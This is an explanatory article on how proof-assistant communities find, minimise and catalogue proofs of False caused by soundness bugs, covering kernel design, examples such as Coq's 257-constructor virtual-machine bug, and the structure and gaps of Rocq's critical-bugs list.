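# How communities find, share and catalogue proofs of False in proof assistants

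## What a proof of False means and which part of the software it tests

A proof assistant is a program in which people write mathematical proofs and which checks every step. Mathematicians use one when a proof is too long or too delicate for a referee to follow, and engineers use one to show that a compiler or cryptographic code meets its specification. Rocq (called Coq until version 9.0, in March 2025), Agda, Lean and Isabelle are among the best known. Proof assistants are useful only so far as they reject wrong proofs, and occasionally someone finds that one of them accepts a wrong proof. People usually demonstrate this by making the program accept a proof of False, the proposition that by definition has no proof. Users and developers collect these demonstrations, cut them down to a few lines and keep public records of them, much as security researchers do with vulnerabilities.

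In the strict sense, a proof of False is a term or script that the checker accepts as proving False, with no declared axiom or unsafe option that would explain it. It results from a soundness bug, which makes the checker accept a proof it should reject. A completeness bug, which makes the checker reject a proof it should accept, is a nuisance but cannot by itself yield False.

One such proof is enough to prove everything else. Rocq, Agda and Lean treat a proposition as a type and a proof of it as a value of that type. Many of these types are inductive, which means that whoever defines one lists its constructors, the permitted ways to build a value. The natural numbers have two, zero and successor. False has none. To prove something from a value of an inductive type, one goes through the constructors and deals with each case. With a value of False in hand there are no cases to deal with, so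 the proof is complete at once, whatever the goal was. Falso, a half-joking package for Coq 8.4 whose documentation Ecosyste.ms reproduces, did exactly this: it took a contradiction discovered by Maxime Dénès and offered a one-step proof of every proposition. (Coq 8.4.6 removed the bug.)

When a proof of False exposes a fault, the checker's approval of another proof is no longer enough to establish its theorem until somebody has worked out whether that proof relies on the fault. The fault does not make existing theorems false.

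### From script to kernel

Few users write out a complete proof by hand. Most write a script that mixes definitions and formulas with tactics, which are small programs that reduce a goal to easier goals. The elaborator turns the script into fully explicit terms, filling in the types and arguments the user left out. The kernel then runs the final check on whether the result is valid.

*Requirements on the Use of Coq in the Context of Common Criteria* (2020), a set of rules from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and Inria, the research institute behind Coq, describes in detail how a proof reaches the kernel. Coq gathers the results of all the steps into a single proof term, and the kernel checks that whole term when the user closes the proof, whether or not the tactics called the kernel earlier. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write their own checkers, Lean's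 kernel computes the type of the submitted term and tests whether it equals the statement the user claimed to prove. It also checks that new inductive types obey the rules.

With this arrangement, which people in the field call the de Bruijn criterion, a bug in proof search should give the user an error message, not a false theorem. An accepted proof of False therefore mainly tests the kernel and the logic it implements. "Small kernel" is a relative term, though. The opening question of the forum thread *Coq trusted kernel code size* cites a figure of 18,000 lines for Coq.

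### The rules that keep False empty

A few rules in the logic stop users from building a value of False. Removing any one of them lets a user prove a contradiction in a couple of lines. The examples here use a simplified notation, in which `name : type := value` is a definition.

Recursive definitions have to terminate, because otherwise a proof can appeal to itself:

```
loop : False
loop := loop
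```

*Type Checking in Lean 4* gives the same circular definition with a number in place of a proof. Lean allows this definition only if it is marked `unsafe`, and never inside a proof. In Rocq, the kernel's guard checker enforces termination by testing, roughly, whether each recursive call works on a smaller piece of the original argument.

Inductive types have to be positive: a constructor may not take as its argument a function that consumes the very type under definition. F*'s *Inductive type definitions*, from the manual of another proof-oriented language, shows what happens otherwise. In the simplified notation:

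```
Bad := mk (Bad -> False)
f : Bad -> False := fun (mk g) => g (mk g)
```

`mk f` is a value of `Bad`, and `f (mk f)` is a proof of False. The function `f` never calls itself, so it passes a termination check on recursive definitions, but evaluating `f (mk f)` never terminates. Rocq and Agda require strict positivity, which also rules out types that occur to the left of two arrows. *Why must inductive types be strictly positive?* points out that the harm those types do is much less obvious. *Impredicative Inductives Need Not be Strictly Positive* (2024) derives False in full from one such type in Rocq, after switching the check off for a single definition.

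A universe is a type whose members are types, and universes come in levels, each a member of the next. Without levels, Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves comes straight back:

```
Tree := mk (A : Type) (A -> Tree)
R := mk {x : Tree | x is not a child of x} (x => x)
```

A tree here consists of an index type `A` and one child for each member of `A`. The children of `R` are exactly the trees that are not their own children, so `R` is its own child if and only if it isn't. Universe levels block the second line. `Tree` ranges over all index types of some level, so it must be one level higher, and a collection of trees is then too large to be an index type. The logician Jean-Yves Girard showed in 1972 that one can derive a contradiction even without inductive types, by a longer argument about orderings, and Antonius Hurkens published a much shorter version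 in 1995. Hurkens' paradox is now a standard tool, and anyone who finds a way to confuse two universe levels can usually adapt it to prove False.

Last, the kernel has to compute correctly. Types can contain programs, so a proof of P(2 + 2) has to count as a proof of P(4), and the kernel runs both sides to find out. This test is conversion. If it wrongly equates True and False, the contradiction is immediate, since True has a trivial proof:

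```
trivial : True
oops : False := trivial
```

Coq 8.5 had this fault. One of its evaluators translated terms into the programming language OCaml for speed, and according to *critical-bugs.md*, the Coq project's own list of soundness bugs, it gave two different identifiers (the Greek letter α and the string `__U03b1_`) the same OCaml name. As a result, according to the entry's heading, Coq could treat True and False as the same. A bug in integer arithmetic can also lead to a proof of False. If conversion equates 0 and 1, a user can define a proposition that is True at 0 and False at 1, and conversion will then equate True and False.

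### Four things that people call a proof of False

People use the phrase for situations that call for quite different repairs.

The theory itself may be inconsistent, so that even a perfect implementation would accept a contradiction. Fixing this requires changing the logic. For example, Per Martin-Löf's 1971 type theory had a type of all types, including itself, which made the theory inconsistent by Girard's paradox. According to its reference manual, Coq has a hierarchy of universes to avoid this problem.

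A proof of False can also arise when the theory is consistent but the program departs from it. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that relied on such a fault. Leonardo de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* traces the fault to a missing check. In one construction, the kernel dropped an argument before anything had checked its type. The rules of Lean's logic require that check, so the repair was to the code.

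A third possibility is that two axioms, or an axiom and a rule of the system, conflict even though each may be harmless alone. Coq's library of sets assumed that equivalent propositions are equal, and after many years Daniel Schepler, Maxime Dénès and Arthur Azevedo de Amorim found that this assumption contradicted the guard checker's criterion for termination. Coq's list classes the case as an incompatibility rather than a bug as such. The developers resolved it in 2014 by making the guard checker stricter.

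Finally, users can introduce a contradiction themselves by declaring a false axiom, leaving a proof unfinished, or turning off a check. In certified work, ANSSI and Inria forbid the options that disable the guard, positivity and universe checks. They also warn that hypotheses describing a product's environment may contradict each other, which would make every theorem about the product vacuous. To rule this out, they ask developers for a model, however trivial, that satisfies all the hypotheses at once. A contradiction that follows from the user's own axiom or option is not a proof of False in the strict sense, but it is the most likely explanation when a newcomer announces one.

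A proof assistant cannot show that its logic is consistent by proving so within that logic. Under Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory with precisely stated axioms that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. An inconsistent theory can, because it can prove anything, so such a proof would not be evidence of consistency. People can instead prove consistency relative to a stronger theory. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, cites his earlier proof that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory remains consistent after adding axioms for any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, which are certain very large sets. This proof doesn't help anyone who doubts the larger theory, but few set theorists do. Gödel's theorem also doesn't rule out proving the separate claim that a program follows its stated rules, which Carneiro has done for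 parts of a kernel.

The recorded contradictions mostly come from ordinary programming mistakes. The edition of Coq's list for version 8.20 has 49 entries under its main heading of fixed bugs. Only six fall under conflicts with library axioms, and three of those are slips in floating-point code or its specification. The rest have titles that any programmer would recognise, about buffer overflows, forgotten substitutions and variables with the wrong index. One reason is that changes to the theory and the code are reviewed differently. A participant in *Coq trusted kernel code size* explains that a serious change to the theory traditionally needs a peer-reviewed paper, whereas a few people regularly read through the implementation. The same participant adds that the specification has bugs too, and calls template polymorphism (a shortcut for reusing a type at several universe levels) outright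 broken. So errors in the theory are harder to separate from errors in the code than the count suggests, particularly where nobody has written the theory down in full.

### Two tests for a claimed contradiction

The quickest test is the assumption report, a command that lists the axioms a theorem rests on. Rocq's command is `Print Assumptions`, which also reports uses of disabled checks, according to the manual's chapter *Vernacular commands*. Lean's is `#print axioms`. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, tells readers to expect at most three standard axioms in the report. An unfinished proof adds another, `sorryAx`.

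For example, in September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a few lines that Lean marked as a correct proof of the theorem. The security firm had found a text-slicing function whose logical definition returned an empty string on a certain absurd input, while the compiled version returned the whole string. Combining the two results gives a contradiction. But a Lean proof can use the compiled result only through an axiom that trusts the compiler for that computation, and the assumption report for this proof listed such an axiom. Trail of Bits says this was not a kernel soundness bug.

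The report can be wrong. From version 8.11 until 8.14, Coq omitted unsafe options from it if the user had set them inside a section (a local block of a file) and then closed that section. An empty report, as with Falso, shows only that the proof of False has some other explanation.

An external checker is a separate program that rechecks finished proofs. Rocq comes with coqchk, which loads no plugins. Lean can export its proofs for programs such as nanoda, written in another language, or Carneiro's lean4lean. If the external checker rejects the proof of False, the fault probably lies in something that only the main system contains. If it accepts the proof, the two programs may share a fault, or the fault may lie in the theory. An acceptance is more informative when the checker is more independent of the main system. The Collatz bug also affected lean4lean, because Carneiro had ported its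 treatment of inductive types from the official kernel. The Lean Language Reference also recommends lean4checker, which replays stored proofs through Lean's own kernel, so it catches code that bypassed the kernel but cannot catch a mistake in the kernel itself.

Neither test checks whether the theorem means what it appears to mean. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, redefines the plus sign on natural numbers as multiplication and then proves 1 + 0 = 0. Lean accepts the proof, the axiom list shows no problem, and lean4checker passes it. The theorem is true under the new notation, so these results are correct and the example isn't a soundness bug, although it misleads the reader.

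### What it takes to reach a bug

Soundness bugs vary greatly in what it takes to trigger them. An ordinary proof script can trigger the most worrying ones, sometimes by accident. Coq 8.10 got long multiplication wrong on 32-bit computers, and Coq's list rates the risk as critical because every computation with a popular library for large numbers was wrong on those machines. Other bugs also need only an ordinary script, but it must contain something unusual, such as a type with more than 256 constructors.

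The next group of bugs needs a plugin or a metaprogram, meaning code that runs inside the proof assistant and builds definitions or proofs automatically. Such code can give the kernel a term that the elaborator would never have let through. The Collatz bug was of this kind. It also matters whether the bad proof still works outside the process that made it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a bug that a metaprogram could exploit only while running in the same process as the kernel, where hostile code already had more direct ways to cheat. The Collatz proof still worked after export, so it also got past comparator, a Lean tool for rechecking proofs from untrusted sources, when comparator ran only the official kernel.

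Some bugs can be triggered only by a file that the software would not produce in normal use. Coq stores checked libraries in compiled files and, as ANSSI and Inria warn, loads them again without checking their contents. The standard defence is to recheck the files with coqchk, but until version 8.19 coqchk did not properly validate the data it read, and a crafted file could crash it or make it run arbitrary code.

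Whether much of this matters in practice depends on who writes the proofs. For a long time people could dismiss it because nobody writes such things by accident, but the Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious. The elaborator and the kernel are also not fully separate. In the Rocq forum thread *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, one participant insists that the elaborator is in theory outside the trusted computing base, the components whose faults could let a false theorem through. But the participant concedes that the elaborator and the kernel share memory, so memory corruption in one can damage the other. Another replies that people therefore do trust the elaborator, at least not to corrupt memory.

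## How users and developers come across a contradiction and reduce it to a short proof

People usually discover a soundness bug through a symptom, such as an ordinary proof that fails for no good reason or a library that compiles without errors but is rejected by coqchk. They then have to work from the symptom to a proof of False. Coq's list of critical bugs names the finder of nearly every bug and occasionally includes a brief note on how they found it. These notes and mailing list messages show how people found soundness bugs before they began using language models to search for them.

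### Where the bugs turned up

Pierre-Marie Pédrot, a Coq developer, found a contradiction in version 8.10.0 while investigating unexpected failures of conversion. The failures involved SProp, a universe of propositions in which any two proofs of the same proposition count as equal. The kernel therefore marks each variable as relevant or irrelevant and doesn't compare irrelevant values. It refers to variables by de Bruijn indices, which count the binders (the places that introduce variables) between a variable's use and its own binder. When the kernel inferred the mark for a function, it got the indices wrong and could look up the wrong variable. If an irrelevant value is marked as relevant, the kernel only rejects some valid proofs, which would explain the failures Pédrot saw. The opposite mistake makes the kernel skip a comparison it needs, so that two different values pass as equal. SProp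 was off by default in 8.10.0, and the developers fixed the bug in 8.10.1.

Matthieu Sozeau similarly found a missing termination check while analysing a bug report, and Gaëtan Gilbert found missing universe constraints while investigating another issue.

Several of the mistakes on Coq's list seem to have been found by reading the code, though no entry states this expressly. On 2 December 2008 Bruno Barras fixed a mistake he had found in the guard checker. When the checker carries a term past further binders, it has to raise the term's variable numbers so that they still refer to the same variables, and in one place it didn't. The mistake probably dated from version 5.10, nobody had opened an issue about it, and the list rates it as unlikely to be hit by chance. This fits a developer rereading the checker better than a user stumbling on a problem, but doesn't prove it. Maxime Dénès likewise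 found and fixed two numbering mistakes in the first months of 2014, one of them more than seven years old. The blog r6.ca preserves another find by Barras, a one-line function from True to False that obtains its argument by calling itself. The blogger recommends it for "troublesome proofs" and regrets that the next version of Coq won't allow it.

Enrico Tassi found issue 3243 by running coqchk on Mathematical Components, a large algebra library. The fault was in Coq's modules, which are named bundles of definitions. When Coq checks a module against an interface, it may have to record universe constraints, such as that level u lies below level v. Coq enforced these constraints while compiling a file but didn't store them in the compiled result. Another file could then load that result and put v below u without an error. Once two levels can each lie below the other, a user can prove False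 with something like Hurkens' paradox. The fault affected versions 8.2 to 8.4 but not coqchk, and Tassi fixed it on 5 March 2014. According to Coq's list, users could have exploited it by mistake. Large libraries are useful for finding faults like this because they combine modules and universes across many files, which small tests seldom do.

### Propositional extensionality and the guard checker

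The conflict that Schepler, Dénès and Azevedo de Amorim found between Coq's guard checker and propositional extensionality, the axiom that equivalent propositions are equal, took longer to understand. One version of the contradiction runs as follows in simplified notation:

```
Box  := wrap (False -> Box)
same : (False -> Box) = Box
loop : Box -> False
loop (wrap x) := loop (x, read as a Box by means of same)
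```

A function from False to Box always exists because it never receives an input, so the proposition "False implies Box" is true. Wrapping a proof of it proves Box too. Any two true propositions are equivalent, and the axiom makes equivalent propositions equal, which gives `same`.

The function `loop` takes a Box apart and finds `x` inside. The guard checker rightly counts `x` as smaller than `wrap x`. But `same` allows `x`, a function, to be treated as a Box, and the checker still counted it as smaller after this change of type. As a Box, `x` can be as large as the value it came from. The recursion therefore never ends, and applying `loop` to any Box gives a proof of False.

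On 6 January 2014 Dénès (2014), in *newbie questions about homotopy theory & advantage of UF/Coq*, traced the problem to how the guard checker defined "smaller" for dependent pattern matching, which is case analysis that can change the types of the values involved. The developers already had a patch, but he wrote that the harder task was to fix the checker without ruling out legitimate recursive definitions on data with dependent types. Later that evening he tried the same construction in Agda, which also accepted it. He cautioned that he had added the equality as an axiom and that people might already know this axiom was inconsistent.

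In late February he posted a second contradiction, this time with coinductive types, whose values may be infinite. A recursive definition of such a value must produce a constructor before it refers to itself, though it need not terminate. Again, an equality between two propositions let a definition pass the check for this rule under one type but break the rule under the other. Dénès didn't yet know whether he had found a bug in Coq's code or a more fundamental problem.

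Andreas Abel, an Agda developer, then translated the example into Agda. He noted that the translation used an older form of coinduction that "was never sound anyway", and that he couldn't reproduce the example with the newer form. Dénès (2014), in *Propositional extensionality*, nevertheless took the translation as a sign of "more than just an implementation bug". This is reasonable because two separately written programs are unlikely to contain the same bug but may well rest on the same mistaken idea.

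Barras and Dénès introduced the stricter guard checker on 28 October 2014, and Rocq's *PropExtensionality.v* still provides the axiom. According to Coq's list, the set library, which assumed the axiom, had been inconsistent since its introduction in version 6.1 without anyone knowing.

### A find from outside

Georgi Guninski found a bug in how Coq compared two of its universes, Prop for propositions and Set for data types such as the booleans. He is a security researcher known for finding holes in web browsers, so he was probably looking for one in Coq too, although the list records only his name. Many users assume proof irrelevance, the axiom that any two proofs of one proposition are equal. This is safe as long as the kernel keeps the two universes apart. A change made in May 2008 and released in version 8.2 broke the comparison, so Coq could treat Set as Prop. The booleans then count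 as a proposition, with `true` and `false` as two proofs of it, so proof irrelevance makes them equal and a contradiction follows. Stéphane Glondu fixed the comparison in September 2010.

The file *proofirrelevance.v* in Coq's test suite contains an example from a beta release of 8.1, where a different, earlier fault also let a type with two distinct values into Prop. According to a comment in the file, this conflicts with classical logic.

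Automated fuzzing, which means running a checker on large amounts of generated input, is a further way to find bugs.

### From a symptom to a few lines

People usually show that a bug in a prover is real by proving a contradiction, as Carneiro (2016) remarked in *Talk on Formal Verification*. A developer can hardly dispute that a proof of False matters, though they can argue about whether an odd equality does. Someone who finds a symptom therefore tries to derive False in as few lines as possible, since the fault might lie in any line that remains.

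Users and developers first isolate the suspicious part in its own file. They then delete a definition or an argument, rerun the checker, and restore the piece if the contradiction disappears. Jason Gross did this with Dénès's coinductive example. He removed an argument in an auxiliary type that he thought was redundant, but Coq then rejected the script with an error message that seemed to wrongly describe the function being defined as a constructor. Dénès later explained that he had added the auxiliary type because of a detail of Coq's guard checker, possibly itself a bug, that "by accident almost prevented the paradox". He could drop the type in the Agda version. A failed deletion can therefore reveal how the checker behaves, and the shortest script may differ between systems.

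The contradiction behind issue 3243 takes several files to reproduce, because the bug is that information gets lost between files. Coq's list has no test for it.

The next step is to remove every axiom and unsafe option that the contradiction doesn't need, then read the assumption report. If an axiom remains, whether the kernel is at fault depends on whether the developers intended to support that axiom. Guninski's bug, for example, refutes proof irrelevance, so it gives False only when proof irrelevance is also assumed. The fault was still in the kernel, because Coq was meant to be compatible with that axiom. In the case of propositional extensionality, the developers first had to decide whether to support it.

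The next step is to run Rocq's external checker, *coqchk*. According to its manual page, an option makes it list the assumptions of what it has verified, along with any use of impredicativity (definitions that quantify over a collection containing the thing they define). This gives users a second assumption report from a separate program. According to the manual page for its successor, Rocqchk, the program returns a non-zero exit code when a type check fails, but also when a library is missing or a file is corrupted. Users therefore have to read the message to know whether the checker rejected the proof.

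If the external checker rejects a contradiction that Coq accepted, the rejection helps locate the fault. Coq's kernel can test conversion with an ordinary evaluator or with either of two faster ones, a virtual machine and a compiler to native code. The external checker has neither of the faster ones, so if the script uses fast evaluation, the fault is probably in one of them.

Users and developers then run the file on older releases to find the release, or even the individual change, that introduced the fault. They can do this quickly by testing a version halfway between one that accepts the contradiction and one that rejects it, then repeating this on the half that remains. But a script may fail on an old version for unrelated reasons, so the fault may be older than the oldest version on which the script works. Coq's list gives the example of issue 9294, a gap in template polymorphism. Gilbert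 found the fault, Pédrot wrote a proof of False for versions 8.5 to 8.9, Sozeau produced variants, and Hugo Herbelin and Gross needed new tricks to make one of them work in 8.4. Nobody found a contradiction for 8.1 to 8.3, although in principle those versions had the same gap.

Rerunning an old contradiction can also expose errors in the description of the bug. In the Rocq forum thread *Old Critical Bug described as affecting virtual machine*, a user set out to reproduce the faulty multiplication of Coq 8.10 on 32-bit computers. In June 2024 the user compiled version 8.10.0 inside a container, an isolated environment that imitated an old 32-bit system, and found that the fault wasn't confined to the virtual machine. The 8.20 edition of Coq's list marks all three evaluators as affected. It still marks coqchk as unaffected because coqchk has no virtual machine, which is a poor reason if the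 ordinary evaluator was wrong too.

### Turning a wrong equality into False

Many evaluator bugs first produce a wrong equality between two values, and one more step is needed to derive False. In Coq's *uint63.v*, for example, an expression shifts a 63-bit number by 129 places and then adds 1. The shift pushes out every bit, so the correct result is 0 + 1 = 1, which is what Coq's ordinary evaluation gives. The virtual machine returned 2 because it mishandled the stack that holds its intermediate results. Combining the two results proves 1 = 2. The original script then used a tactic that derives False from an equality between different values.

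Each evaluator's answer would be harmless if nothing else evaluated the expression, but the kernel accepts answers from both, and this produces the contradiction. Coq's *bug_16831.v* has the same structure. Ordinary evaluation shows that a certain value is `true`, while both fast evaluators used to evaluate it to `false`. The definition in that file contains an unused local variable that holds `false`. According to Coq's list, the evaluators expanded a definition in the wrong environment, that is, with the wrong set of variable values.

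Once the developers have fixed a bug, they can add the contradiction to the test suite. The test must pass when the proof fails, which is possible with Coq's `Fail` command, since it succeeds only if the command after it produces an error. Both files now put `Fail` before the step that used to succeed. If a later change reintroduces the bug, that step succeeds again, `Fail` reports an error, and the test suite stops.

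Contradictions that nobody saves this way can get lost. Catalin Hritcu found a bug in the virtual machine's 31-bit arithmetic in which the interpreter failed to remove values from its stack. Its entry in Coq's list reads "exploit: lost?". The bug's description closely resembles that of the stack fault in *uint63.v*, so that file may contain his contradiction, rewritten for 63-bit numbers.

### Issue 4157: more than 256 constructors

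The best-known contradiction in Coq, and the one behind Falso, relies only on arithmetic with small whole numbers. Dénès and Pédrot found it in the virtual machine, which translates terms into bytecode for an interpreter written in C. The bytecode identifies constructors by number, called a tag, and types with more than 256 constructors ran out of distinct tags.

One byte can hold 256 different numbers, 0 to 255. If a larger number goes into a single byte, only the remainder after division by 256 survives. Take a type with 257 constructors:

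```
T := c0 | c1 | c2 | ... | c255 | c256
```

Constructor `c0` gets tag 0, `c1` gets tag 1, and so on up to `c255` with tag 255. For `c256` the remainder is 256 - 256 = 0, which is already the tag of `c0`. When the virtual machine compares `c0` with `c256` it compares 0 with 0, and the kernel accepts that the two constructors are equal. (The real virtual machine treats constructors with and without arguments differently, which this version leaves out.)

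To finish the proof, one defines a proposition that depends on a member of `T`:

```
P c0 := True
P c  := False      (for every other constructor c)
wrong : c0 = c256  (accepted by the virtual machine)
```

`P c0` is True and has a trivial proof. Since `c0` equals `c256`, that proof also proves `P c256`, which is False.

The last step has to use ordinary evaluation. The virtual machine picks the branch of a definition by the constructor's tag, so it would mistake `c256` for `c0` again and compute `P c256` as True. As with the shifted number, the contradiction requires two evaluators that give different answers. coqchk was not affected because it has no virtual machine.

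The bug first appeared in version 8.1 and was still present in 8.4pl5. Benjamin Grégoire fixed it in the development version in late March 2015 and backported the fix to versions 8.4, 8.3 and 8.2 on 1 April.

Later versions have an explicit limit. In Coq 8.20.1, according to *vmerrors.ml*, the virtual machine handles types with up to 16,777,216 constructors without arguments and slightly more with arguments, and refuses to compile anything larger. The programmer concedes in a comment that the figure is arbitrary but adds that "nobody needs more". Raising the limit makes the virtual machine more useful, but the refusal is the important part for soundness, because a type that is too large now leads to an error message instead of a repeated tag.

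Some real programs have types with hundreds of constructors. Carneiro, Barton and colleagues (2023) discussed Lean's limit on constructors, which is slightly below 256 because Lean's runtime reserves the numbers from 245 upwards. Reid Barton objected that 250 was far too low because the source of GHC, the Haskell compiler, contains a type with about 700 constructors, one for each primitive operation. Another participant, Trebor Huang, remembered the Coq bug eight years after it was fixed.

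### The reaction to issue 4157

The joke package Falso appeared almost at once. Ecosyste.ms dates its repository to 24 March 2015, two days before the earliest date that Coq's list gives for the repair. In *A proof of false in Coq*, Guillaume Claret presented Falso as an implementation of "the Falso proof system" and gave instructions for using it "in a tedious development". Coq users could install Falso through the package manager opam until it disappeared because of what Claret calls "political turmoil". He still thought it would be cool to maintain a package with a proof of False for each version of Coq.

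Others used the bug to criticize the field. In The Shape of Code's *Coq used to prove that false is true*, the blogger noted that Coq's tracker already held more than 4,000 bugs and that this one stood out only because somebody had used it to prove that false is true. He expected it to be "a standing joke" for years and hoped it would make formal methods researchers take themselves less seriously. He wrote that when he had pointed out serious faults in their papers, they had replied, in effect, that the problems didn't matter because the work was important.

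A proof of False that anybody can install is embarrassing for a proof checker's developers, but it doesn't mean that anybody has believed a wrong theorem. In February 2016 Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, wrote that as far as he knew nobody had ever published a machine proof of a theorem that turned out to be false, and that users themselves had generally recognised the errors in their systems. Carneiro replied that, taken literally, every proof of False is a machine proof of something false. But he agreed with the substance, and didn't think a prover bug had caused a subtle flaw in any major result.

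## The Rocq list of critical bugs

Rocq's list of soundness bugs, `critical-bugs.md`, is a text file that comes with the source code. According to Rocq's notes on version 8.11, it documents the known critical bugs of Coq and the releases they affect. The developers don't explain why they started it, but its fields make the purpose fairly clear. They tell a user who hears about a bug whether their version has it, whether they could have run into it by accident, and whether coqchk would have detected it. The file also gathers information that would otherwise be hard to find, since a dozen of the fixed bugs have no known issue number.

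The file covers bugs in stable releases found since version 8.0. The developers never define "critical" and apply it broadly. Most entries are faults that let the kernel accept a proof it should reject. But the list also includes a fault in 32-bit arithmetic that never reached a release, a conflict between axioms that affected only versions 7.3.1 and 7.4, and cases where the assumption report is incomplete. Three entries are memory errors in the fast evaluators that allow arbitrary code to run inside the kernel's process.

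### One entry in full: template polymorphism

The entry for issue 9294 is among the most complete in Coq's list. It concerns template polymorphism, a shortcut for reusing a type at several universe levels.

| Field | What it records | Issue 9294 |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The part of the software at fault | Template polymorphism |
| Introduced | The change or version that brought the bug in | 23 May 2006, in a change by Hugo Herbelin |
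| Impacted released versions | Releases with the bug | At least 8.4 to 8.9.1; in theory also 8.1 to 8.3 |
| Impacted development branches | Unreleased code with the bug | 8.4 to 8.9, and probably 8.1 onwards |
| Impacted coqchk versions | Whether the external checker has the bug too | Presumably all; 8.4 and 8.9 accept the proof of False |
| Fixed in | The repair, with its author and date | 8.10.0, by Dénès and Sozeau, August 2019 |
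| Found by | The finder, and sometimes how | Gilbert, with proofs of False by four others |
| Exploit | Where to find the proof of False | A file in the test suite |
| GH issue number | The discussion on GitHub | 9294 |
| Risk | The chance of hitting the bug by accident | Moderate |

Template polymorphism lets a single definition of lists work at different universe levels. The type `list A` should have the same universe level as `A`, so that a list of numbers is small and a list of types is large. If the definition had one fixed level, that level would have to be high enough for the largest lists in the program, and lists of numbers would count as large too. Since 2006 the kernel has instead set the level at each use from the level of the actual argument.

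This is safe only if the definition makes sense at every level that can go into the blank. Suppose the kernel accepted a definition on the assumption that its level u is below another level v. When somebody uses the definition with w in place of u, the kernel has to check that w is also below v. The kernel wasn't collecting these conditions, so a user could pick a w that wasn't below v. They then had a type at a lower level than its contents allowed, which is what Hurkens' paradox needs.

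Barras had found a special case years earlier, in which a definition had two parameters at the same level. Sharing a level imposes a condition, because any change to one parameter's level must also be valid for the other, and the kernel failed to preserve that condition. Herbelin fixed this case in October 2011. The August 2019 repair was meant to cover the general problem, but it missed definitions that use one level both for a parameter and inside a constructor. Gilbert found this gap while investigating another issue and fixed it in November 2019.

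According to Rocq's changelog, version 9.0 (March 2025) changed the rules so that a level counts as a blank only if it appears exactly once among the parameters and nowhere in the types of the constructors. This rules out the sharing behind both Barras's bug and the November 2019 one. Pédrot, who made the change, also turned template types into a special case of universe polymorphism, Rocq's general mechanism for definitions that work at many levels, so the kernel no longer has to add separate constraints each time a template type is used.

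### What the list contains

The 8.20.0 edition has 56 entries. Fifty are fixed, including one that probably nobody could have exploited, and six are not. The edition in Coq 8.16.1 had 42 entries. The comparison below sorts both editions under the later one's headings.

| Area | Typical fault | 8.16.1 | 8.20.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators used for conversion | Different values count as equal | 16 | 19 |
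| Universes | A condition on levels gets lost | 7 | 7 |
| Typing rules | A variable has the wrong number | 5 | 6 |
| Conflicts with library axioms | An axiom contradicts a rule or a computation | 5 | 6 |
| Modules | The check against an interface is incomplete | 3 | 5 |
| Primitive projections (built-in access to the fields of a record) | A recursive definition escapes the guard checker | 2 | 3 |
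| Other fixed bugs | Various | 2 | 3 |
| Not fixed | Various | 1 | 6 |
| Probably not exploitable | Wrong 31-bit arithmetic | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **42** | **56** |

The evaluators account for well over a third of the fixed bugs, and many of these come from optimizations. For example, in Coq's logic, changing a built-in array produces a new array and leaves the old one as it was. Copying the whole array for each change would be slow, so the implementation overwrites the data and records how to undo the change in case the old version is needed. Up to version 8.16.0, conversion sometimes compared the overwritten data without first undoing the changes. Maxime Buyse and Andres Erbsen found this bug, which affected all three evaluators and coqchk.

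The native compiler had a bug from version 8.5 to 8.16.0. A function type consists of an input type and an output type, and the compiler compared the wrong components when it tested two function types for equality. Guillaume Melquiond found the mistake, and the developers rated its risk as "systematic".

Bugs with universes are usually harder to reach. In 8.10, the kernel simplified the level two steps above Set to the level one step above it. The universe at the lower level should be a member of the one at the higher level, so treating the levels as equal made a universe a member of itself. Ordinary scripts never triggered this because the elaborator replaces such expressions with fresh levels before they reach the kernel. Gilbert had to adapt Hurkens' paradox to get around the replacement. The developers saw a mild risk from plugins, which can build such levels directly.

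Of the six unfixed bugs, two are memory errors in the fast evaluators and two are omissions in the assumption report. The other two concern names in the kernel and coqchk's checks on built-in operations. The highest rating the developers give any of the six is moderate. They give it to the omissions in the assumption report, and only for users who don't run coqchk, which rejects the affected files. One of the omissions was still open in August 2026, according to VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking*.

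### How the list grew, and what is missing from it

The later edition has 14 more entries than the 8.16.1 edition, but seven of the added entries describe bugs that the developers already knew about and hadn't written up. GitHub numbers issues in order, and these seven have lower numbers than the newest issue in the 8.16.1 edition. Three of them were on a line at the top of that edition that began "To add", although the developers had fixed them in version 8.8.1. The other four remain unfixed, so most of the increase from one unfixed bug to six comes from recording known bugs late.

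The release note for Coq 8.8.1 announced four critical fixes, but only three entries in the 8.20.0 edition of the list give 8.8.1 as the version with the fix. The fourth bug is either missing from the list or recorded without that version number. A list that people fill in years later, partly from memory, will be missing some bugs altogether, and readers can't tell from the list how many.

The existing entries have many gaps. Among the 49 fixed bugs, 14 have no stated risk and 16 have no clear answer on coqchk. For some bugs, the list no longer leads to a proof of False. The entry on the axioms for real numbers has the note "need to find the example again", and the one on a missing termination check from 2014 has "to be done (?)". Some details cannot be right. One repair is dated "26-39 Mar 2015" in both editions. The entry for the lost 31-bit exploit gives 8.5 as the version that introduced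 the bug but lists only earlier versions as affected.

The number of entries also depends on how the developers group bugs. One sentence at the end of the file mentions, "from memory", several bugs in beta releases. Another lists six possible kernel bugs that may not have been exploitable, plus "various other bugs" in 8.0 or 8.1 that nobody has assessed. One of the six is "Georges' bug", with a reference to a commit. A full entry gives the same commit as the fix for a bug that Georges Gonthier found in the ordinary evaluator, along with a proof of False. So the developers seem to have recorded this bug twice, once as exploitable and once as possibly not exploitable.

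By the 8.20.0 edition, the developers had removed "work in progress" from the heading and filled in several missing repairs. The list is good evidence that particular bugs existed, but totals and rates taken from it are rougher and more likely to be too low than too high.

### Who found the bugs

At least one of four developers is credited in 36 of the 55 entries for fixed and unfixed bugs. Gilbert appears in 13, Pédrot and Dénès in nine each, and Melquiond in eight. All eight of Melquiond's bugs are in the evaluators, and Gilbert found most of the universe bugs.

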